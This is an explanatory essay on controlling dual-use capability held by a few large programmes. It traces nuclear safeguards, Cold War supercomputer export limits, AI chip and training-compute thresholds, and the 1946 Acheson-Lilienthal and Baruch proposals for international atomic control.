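# Governing access to dual-use capability held by a few large programmes, from nuclear enrichment to frontier AI training

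## What concentrated dual-use capability is and why governments can control it

A dual-use capability is an ability, together with the equipment and knowledge behind it, that serves both civilian and military ends. The operator of a uranium centrifuge plant can use the same machines to make fuel for power reactors or material for a bomb. A company that trains a large AI model may end up with one that finds software flaws, which is as useful for breaking into systems as for securing them.

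Both undertakings also need a large programme, meaning an organised public or private effort that only a few actors have the money, equipment and staff to run. Many dual-use technologies do not. Encryption software, for example, protects both bank transfers and military orders, and anyone with a computer can copy it. US export rules did not stop it from spreading, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. Nuclear weapons spread less than President Kennedy feared. He thought 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts ten that ever got them, one of which, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Controls do not fully explain this, since the bomb is hard to build anyway, but that difficulty is part of the reason the controls could work.

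### Enrichment and training

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so that the heavier molecules drift outward. Each machine changes the mixture only slightly, so a plant links many of them in chains. Reactor fuel needs only a low share of uranium-235, and the operator can reach the high share needed for a weapon by putting the same gas through more stages.

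Outsiders therefore have to watch the material and the people who run the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this through safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in declared uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Article III of the treaty also bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to such a state unless IAEA safeguards apply there (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Governments usually enforce such rules through export licences, which permit the holder to send a controlled item, or knowledge of it, to a foreign destination or person. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans chemical arms and provides for inspection of industry. The Coordinating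 Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), now defunct, had no inspectors. The United States and its allies used it during the Cold War to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

In an AI training run, thousands of specialised chips process text and other data, often for months, and adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total count of arithmetic operations on real numbers, and several governments have written FLOP thresholds into their rules. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2 three years earlier.

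After a training run, the developer can publish the weights or keep them and sell hosted access, in which the developer's servers answer customers' requests. The choice matters greatly to governments because a developer can cut off a hosted customer within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes 79 of a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025 to Chinese organisations and 68 to American ones. This sample uses a broad definition of "frontier", and far fewer organisations can pay for the largest training runs.

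### Why concentration gives a government a hold

To control something, a government has to be able to see it, deny people access to it and count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper that Belfield co-wrote, calls these properties detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and argues that the concentrated supply of high-end chips strengthens all three.

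Cost limits who can train frontier models even without government action. Belfield puts the cost of the GPT-4 training run at $41 million and expected later runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. He calculated that if the trend held until 2030, a frontier run would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. Few organisations could pay for such a run, and it would be hard to hide.

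Production of the chips is highly concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a working AI chip. Akimitsu measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000.

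HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a firm with 90 per cent of a market contributes 90², or 8,100. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu's figures, as of July 2026, follow.

| Step | Leading share | Index |
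|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

AI chips also depend on a small number of fabrication plants, fewer than 20 according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), secret plants are not a serious worry at present because a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

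Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of exporting states that agree on rules for selling nuclear goods, and each dual-use good on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so by this measure it is more concentrated. Belfield adds that its key firms are in only five places, all on friendly terms with one another: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He also points out that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation goes out of date within a few years. A buyer who loses access to new chips therefore falls behind, unlike one with a store of uranium.

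The comparison is good evidence that a would-be controller has few firms to persuade, but weaker evidence that frontier AI is easier to contain than the bomb. One problem is that "many steps" leaves out some that are less concentrated. Akimitsu reports that five firms share 90 per cent of silicon wafers and another five share 70 per cent of chip-making equipment. A more serious problem is that the comparison counts the makers of parts but not the parts already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges new production considerably easier to track than chips that customers already have.

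It also leaves out finished models. Akimitsu's index for organisations that release frontier models was only about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal-sized developers (10,000 divided by the index). On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, use is spread across a dozen providers, and Chinese models with published weights drew about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026. OpenRouter covers only part of AI use. Still, controlling every lithography machine in the world would not let a government control a model that people have already downloaded.

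Control over the chip supply chain is divided among governments. Washington can stop an export from California by refusing a licence, but it needs the Dutch government's help to stop the export of a machine from ASML. China has some control too. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and according to Akimitsu it put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. China is also building its own chip industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which favours monitoring the chip supply chain, acknowledges that Chinese producers already make some notable AI chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that real Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades off. He also acknowledged that governments' control would weaken if capability stopped tracking computing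 power, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites.

### What control has to trade off

The IAEA's founding statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. These aims are in tension, and the record suggests that the civilian benefits always come with some military danger. According to Vermeer, Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced many of the most important elements of today's non-proliferation regime.

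An inspector who sees enough of a plant to be certain it is harmless may also see enough to copy it. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms-control agreements during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons on managing this trade-off between transparency and security from nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements. The trade-off may be sharper for AI than in any of those cases, since a copied set of model weights is the whole product and fits on a few drives.

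Controls can also do harm, which has to be weighed against the risk they address. US export rules encouraged companies to sell deliberately weakened "export-grade" encryption products abroad, and Vermeer reports that this practice was implicated in vulnerabilities that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard for public-safety organisations. Advocates of chip controls answer that their controls would cover very few chips. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule confined to them would leave nearly all computing unaffected, but it would work only as long as dangerous models need those chips.

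### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Some writers favour the comparison with nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts AI chips in the same class as fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons, on the grounds that restricting the critical input restricts the weapon. Belfield similarly compares training to enrichment and chips to uranium.

The parallel between uranium and AI chips is loose. Uranium passes through a plant and becomes the product, so inspectors can weigh what enters and what leaves. A chip is more like the centrifuge than the uranium, because it stays in place and does the next job. By counting chips, inspectors can learn how much someone could compute, but not what they actually computed.

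Vermeer argues that a nuclear-style regime would suit AI only if the technology posed serious risks of broad harm, required substantial resources to acquire and use, and involved physical assets that someone could monitor and control. Frontier training meets the last two conditions fairly well. Running a finished model meets them less well, because anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the training. Vermeer doubted in 2024 that there was enough agreement about the risk. Nuclear planners had concrete scenarios and the memory of Hiroshima, while the catastrophic scenarios for AI were still vague. If dangerous models became easy to build on ordinary hardware, he would instead follow the example of genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s paused risky experiments until they had agreed on guidelines.

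*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Its main finding is that much of this work does not depend on close similarity between the two technologies. The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. They mostly acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software, private companies lead it, it moves faster, and chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. Some borrow concepts, such as by reworking mutual assured destruction into a theory of mutual sabotage between AI powers. Others collect failures to avoid, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a scheme to preserve American dominance. Still others use the boldness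 of such plans to argue for considering ambitious proposals today.

This seems right, but Hatz included only works that use nuclear cases to make recommendations for AI, so authors who think the comparison is useless had little chance of getting in. Both camps could use the argument in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historical critique from RWTH Aachen in Germany, that the nuclear regime consists of the instruments states were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones available.

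The most damaging objection, if it holds, is that nobody can separate civilian from military AI. Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, accepts that nuclear technology is partly separable, because reactor fuel and bomb material differ in enrichment level, which inspectors can measure. He argues that civilian and military AI share the same models, training methods and hardware and differ only in where people deploy them. Parts of his wider case are shaky. He calls the barriers to entry low but puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Belfield projects far higher costs.

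He has a point about separability, but it counts against some kinds of control more than others. It is a problem for a government that wants to permit civilian AI everywhere and forbid military AI, because nobody has yet found AI's equivalent of an enrichment level to separate the two. A government can still license chips, or decide which customers get hosted access to a model's strongest hacking abilities, without drawing that distinction.

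## Deciding what to control: lists, performance limits and training-compute thresholds

A government that licenses exports of chips or computers usually specifies which ones need a licence in a control list. Each entry names an item, a measurable property, a limit on that property and the duty that applies above the limit. In the early 1990s, for example, the American list covered digital computers, and a company needed a licence to export any that exceeded 195 million operations per second. The licence could come with conditions, as it did when Cray sold a supercomputer to India in the 1980s. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, mentions round-the-clock surveillance, software that audits the machine's use, and restrictions on who may operate it.

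A numerical limit is easy to apply because an exporter can check a product against it using a data sheet, without knowing what the buyer intends. Governments limit computing speed as a proxy for the ability to do tasks such as designing a warhead or breaking a cipher, but the link between speed and those tasks weakens as technology changes. American officials spent about twenty years trying to keep up with this problem in supercomputers, and the people now writing limits for AI face it too.

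### CoCom and the early supercomputer limits

CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, grew out of an informal agreement among Western allies in 1949. It kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. Every decision needed the consent of all members, and the committee could not punish violators. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union eight machines for milling propellers. American officials believed the sale made Soviet submarines much harder to detect.

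Goodman and colleagues nonetheless judge that the controls on powerful computers worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected, with few known cases of an adversary secretly acquiring and using one. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) cite the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology, revealed after the bloc collapsed, as evidence of CoCom's effect. But central planning would have held Soviet computing back anyway, which weakens that evidence. Controlling supercomputers was also a fairly small job, since only a few existed and American firms made almost all of them.

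In the 1980s, personal computers became a mass product that no one could track, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. Meanwhile, Japanese firms began to compete at the top of the market. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly, at first by listing the ten or so fastest machines by name. They didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition instead, set at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. Unlike a list of names, a numerical threshold also covers machines nobody has built yet.

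### MTOPS and the rising limit

In 1990 CoCom adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance, which uses millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as its unit. Its basic step multiplies the rate at which a processing element works by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits it handles at a time:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

R is the rate in millions of operations per second and WL is the word length in bits. With 64-bit words the bracket equals 1, so a processor that does 100 million operations per second scores 100 MTOPS. With 32-bit words, it scores about 67 at the same rate. Further rules combine the scores of several processors. The measure depends only on hardware, so officials can compare very different designs without asking what software will run on them.

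The United States and Japan set their limit at 195 MTOPS in 1991, but it didn't last. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to the first, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, and sales to the second needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. The third tier, about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, had separate limits for military and civilian buyers. Sales to the fourth, which included Iran and Libya, were essentially banned.

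| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Joint US-Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| 1996 | 2,000 / 7,000 | Military / civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 / 12,300 | Military / civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
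| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The last figure is nearly a thousand times the first. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many of them would have needed a licence for a civilian buyer in China. In 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested some form of indexing.

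### Choosing the number

Goodman and colleagues argued that a performance limit on computers makes sense only if some important military tasks need very fast computers, countries of concern have the skill to carry out those tasks, and governments can in practice control the machines. The limit must therefore be above the speed of the fastest computer that governments can't control and below the speed that the important tasks need, since a higher limit would leave computers capable of those tasks uncontrolled.

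In mid-1995 they put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, based on how many machines of a given type firms sold, how small the machines were, how easily owners could upgrade them, and whether resellers handled them. They also found a group of military research tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000.

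Officials could set the limit at the bottom of the range, controlling every machine that could be controlled, or just below the level needed for the least demanding military task that uncontrollable machines could not perform. They could also weigh exports against security. If many customers wanted machines slightly above the bottom of the range and few military tasks needed them, the sales might justify no longer trying to prevent those tasks.

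The range was narrowing from both ends, though, because the fastest uncontrollable computer got faster every year and better algorithms reduced the computing that each existing task needed. Goodman and colleagues expected the bottom of the range to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, which would put it above the level needed for the first group of tasks within about two years. New and more demanding tasks could widen the range again, but nobody could count on them. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months.

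The evidence behind the numbers in this scheme was weak. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), found no empirical support for the claim that machines below a certain speed were uncontrollable. For example, the Stanford team put the number of units at which sales become difficult to track anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials also couldn't explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS when the study called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable. The new limits cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997.

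### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limits applied to individual computers, but a buyer could link many small ones. Goodman and colleagues had warned that control would fail if the industry moved from specially built supercomputers to ordinary building blocks that users could combine, though they gave such clusters little attention in their figures. By 2000 this had happened. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for China and Russia was 28,000. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective.

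A cluster is not always a good substitute for a single fast machine. Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that operating a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that clusters didn't match stand-alone high-performance computers. The State Department, however, argued that clustering had made effective control impossible.

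GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) then criticised the jump to 190,000 MTOPS partly because it would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to assemble themselves. This criticism is compatible with GAO's verdict two years earlier, despite the apparent conflict, because a limit that fails to deny a capability can still make it slower, more expensive and less reliable to get. Goodman and colleagues considered such a delay worthwhile.

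The measure itself had also become outdated. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. Government, industry and academic specialists who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen.

### Which military tasks needed the speed

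GAO used *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), the Stanford team's follow-up study, to count 172 military applications that Americans had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report justifying that export limit discussed only 22 of them. For the next big increase in the limit, GAO calculated that machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

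These figures reflect what the Pentagon owned more than what the work required, so they can overstate how useful the decontrolled machines were. Defense officials told GAO that people use the most powerful computer available to them. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the common example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. A later designer might get the answer sooner on a machine a hundred times faster, but the aircraft could be designed without it.

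A 1998 Energy Department study found that personal computers were adequate for the simple nuclear weapon designs a new nuclear state would probably make. Faster machines would help China's programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because China had test data to feed into simulations. India and Pakistan had also gained useful data from their tests in May 1998. The value of a computer therefore depended on what else its owner had, such as test data, and a single speed limit could not reflect this. The Stanford team had asked the US national security agencies which countries could use which machines productively, and received few answers.

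Expected computer sales largely determined the limits. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the performance of a 26,000 MTOPS computer that manufacturers expected to sell widely the next year. Defense officials told GAO that the 2002 limit was based on the market and a judgement about what was controllable, not on a list of military tasks. Ten companies were forecast to be selling computers near 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002, but GAO found only one, Unisys. When a government considers lifting a control, it matters whether other countries can supply the item, and here the Commerce Department relied on the industry's word.

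### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group that replaced CoCom, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. The United States switched to it in 2006. The measure counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, and it adds up the processors in a machine after giving each a weight:

APP = Σ Wᵢ × Rᵢ

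R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The American limit began at 0.75 "weighted teraflops". A computer with 500 ordinary processors, each doing 5 billion operations per second, has a combined speed of 2.5 trillion operations per second and scores 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. About 167 vector processors of the same speed would reach the limit.

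The weights reduced the score of machines made from ordinary processors, so the limit affected specialised supercomputers most. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that critics thought the change merely replaced one measure of relative speed with another. Adjusted peak performance also excludes calculations with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. AI training mostly uses these, but nobody had much reason to worry about the omission at the time.

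### Measuring an AI chip

When the Commerce Department restricted AI chips in October 2022, it used a measure now called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. Chips can often do twice as many operations per second if each uses half as many bits, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting the speed for a different number format.

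Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 gives the same score. This is about 4 per cent over the limit of 4,800.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but a slower connection, and sold it in China. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed condition. It also added a test of performance density, meaning total processing performance divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit with larger numbers of small, efficient chips. Clustering is an old problem for such controls, because buyers can respond to any limit on one component by combining more components that fall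 below it. Manufacturers can also design products to fall just below a published limit.

### Limits on the training run

Another approach is to measure the whole training run, however many chips the developer uses. Regulators express this as total FLOP, and a common estimate is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the threshold in European law and well below the one American lawmakers have preferred.

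| Measure | Limit | Legal status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights (January 2025) | 10^26 | Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
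| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 |

The United States no longer has a general federal training-compute limit, though the number remains in state law. The duties attached to such limits vary by jurisdiction. In the EU, a developer above the limit must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Exceeding the limit creates only a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the limit. California requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, with heavier duties for companies with larger revenues. None of these laws requires permission before training, so they are much milder than an export licence requirement.

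The revoked federal order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It tried to tie the threshold to a particular danger, because a biological model can be worrying at a size that would be unremarkable for a chatbot.

### How a fixed training limit decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, much as programmers did with the tasks in the Stanford study. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is

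t = ln 10 / ln r

If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). If it falls by a factor of six each year, a tenfold fall takes about 1.3 years. At the slower rate, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 about two years later and 10^24 about two years after that. A developer could then train a model with that ability while staying far below the American limit, even though the law and the danger had not changed.

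Regulators could lower the limit each year to keep pace, but computing is also becoming more plentiful, so a falling limit would cover more and more developers. Belfield wants and expects the limit to rise instead, so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. He thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP may be possible by 2030, which would use 2,000 times the computation of a model at today's American limit.

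A limit that follows a fixed danger has to fall, while one that follows the few largest developers has to rise, and better measurement won't remove this conflict. American officials faced the same choice with supercomputers and raised the limit every time, because industry complained about every machine caught unnecessarily and nobody could show which military tasks would no longer be covered. Raising an AI limit makes sense if the worst dangers are always at the frontier, but much less sense if a certain level of skill at, say, designing pathogens is dangerous whoever has it and however old the model is.

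The newer laws at least allow for revision. The European Commission can change its limit without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, as often as Goodman and colleagues recommended. A yearly review can still lead to a change in the wrong direction.

### Computation after the main training run

A developer can also improve a model after the initial run, for example by training it further on difficult problems and rewarding correct answers. California's law counts this later training towards the limit. It does not count the computation the finished model uses to answer questions, although many current models do better when they can work through a problem at length or try it many times.

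Using a model takes very little computation compared with training it. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Writing a million tokens of reasoning about one problem would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, around one fifty-millionth of the computation used to train the model. A customer could do this thousands of times without changing the training total. As with clusters, the limit applies to one unit, and the user gets more out of it by combining many uses.

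Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The student may need only a short training run, and its 6 × parameters × tokens estimate leaves out the much larger computation that went into the teacher. Lawmakers can try to count the teacher's computation as well, but regulators may struggle to find out which model was the teacher.

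### Compute limits or capability tests

An alternative is to test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. This is closer to what a government cares about, and controls would apply only to models with dangerous skills, whatever their size. Executive Order 14409, for instance, relies on classified capability benchmarks.

Belfield's case for compute limits is mainly about timing. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. It often learns what the model can do only after training, and sometimes only after release. By then someone could steal the weights, or the developer may already have published them. A compute limit lets a government ask about security and testing plans while there is still time to change them. It also does not affect most of the industry. Belfield expects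 the few companies that can afford frontier runs to do them only once or twice a year, and thinks compliance would cost little compared with the run itself.

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough time. In the second case, a more patient customer might succeed later. The more an ability depends on computation used when the model runs, the less a single test before release can rule it out.

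These arguments favour using compute limits and tests together, as Belfield also proposes. A government can use the compute limit to choose which training runs to examine beforehand, and tests during and after training to help decide whether the developer needs more safeguards or should delay release. If the limit is used only to select runs, it can be fairly crude, because crossing it leads to an examination and not a ban. The most serious error is then to miss capable models below the limit, which nobody has to examine. Efficiency gains and distillation will make more of those models capable, so regulators would also have to test some of them, starting with any whose results look too good for the computation their developers report.

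## Keeping the technology with few holders: monopoly, shared ownership and supply of services

After choosing what to control, a government has to decide who may hold it. One approach is to leave the technology with one or a few holders and give everyone else only what it produces, such as reactor fuel, a vaccine or a model's answers. Since 1945, governments have proposed an international agency as the holder, held the technology themselves, agreed to limit it to two laboratories, and let companies sell the product without giving buyers access to the machines.

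### An international owner for atomic energy

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a federal electricity and development agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, was its physicist, and the other three were company executives. The group produced what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

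In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected inspection of countries that had promised not to build bombs as the sole safeguard. Most people favoured that approach at the time, and the consultants themselves had started from it seven weeks earlier. Peaceful and military programmes share many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to work out what the owner intended. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single gaseous diffusion plant, the main type of enrichment plant then in use, would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

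The inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want a job made up of policing and auditing. Countries would also remain rivals under inspection, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

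*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies would keep the less dangerous work, including most research. The report's chapter on rivalry explains that this would make violations much easier to recognise. Only the Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority would also do research, including on weapons, to help its staff recognise new methods and to give people a reason to join.

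The scheme depended on uranium being essential to start a chain reaction and on rich deposits occurring in relatively few places. The consultants thought the problem would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have been obtained from clay or iron.

International ownership did not remove the danger that a country would seize a plant on its own soil. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, acknowledged this in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He wanted the plants and stockpiles spread around the world, which would at least stop any one country from seizing them all.

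### Why the Soviet Union refused

Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan but insisted on adding swift penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working.

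Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and then discuss how to check on one another, and the veto would stay. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have given up its bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check whether others were building them.

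The American side also worried about what it would give away by negotiating. Acheson's committee estimated that the technical information delegates needed to judge the plan might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Knowledge of how to build the bomb itself would be shared last. The consultants accepted, in a passage that Atomic Archive also reproduces, that any plan of this kind would probably end the American monopoly sooner, but they expected it to end anyway.

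Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Moscow took the talks seriously as politics. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov attacked the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. One of his scientific advisers warned him that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. But Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

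On 31 December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it from going further. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, softer terms on the veto or the timetable probably would not have saved it. Agreement was so hard because one side already had the bomb and the other expected to have it soon. We can learn very little from the episode about whether an international agency could have run the plants well, because it was never tried.

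### The American monopoly and Britain's bomb

In August 1946, without waiting for the United Nations, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of every plant in the country that could produce enriched uranium or plutonium in quantity. The only exceptions were research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also owned all the material these plants produced. It could distribute some to hospitals and researchers, but never enough for a weapon to any one of them, and it had to take the material back from anyone who misused it.

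Private companies could still run the plants. The Commission hired them under contracts that required frequent inspection and barred them from subcontracting any work without permission. The government therefore did not need all the skills itself, as long as it owned the equipment and the product.

The Act also barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. According to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), Prime Minister Clement Attlee had been pressing President Truman for cooperation since August 1945 and had received little but soothing replies. On 8 January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The ministers in charge of spending were not at the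 meeting. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs." Britain tested the bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* puts the yield at about 25 kilotons.

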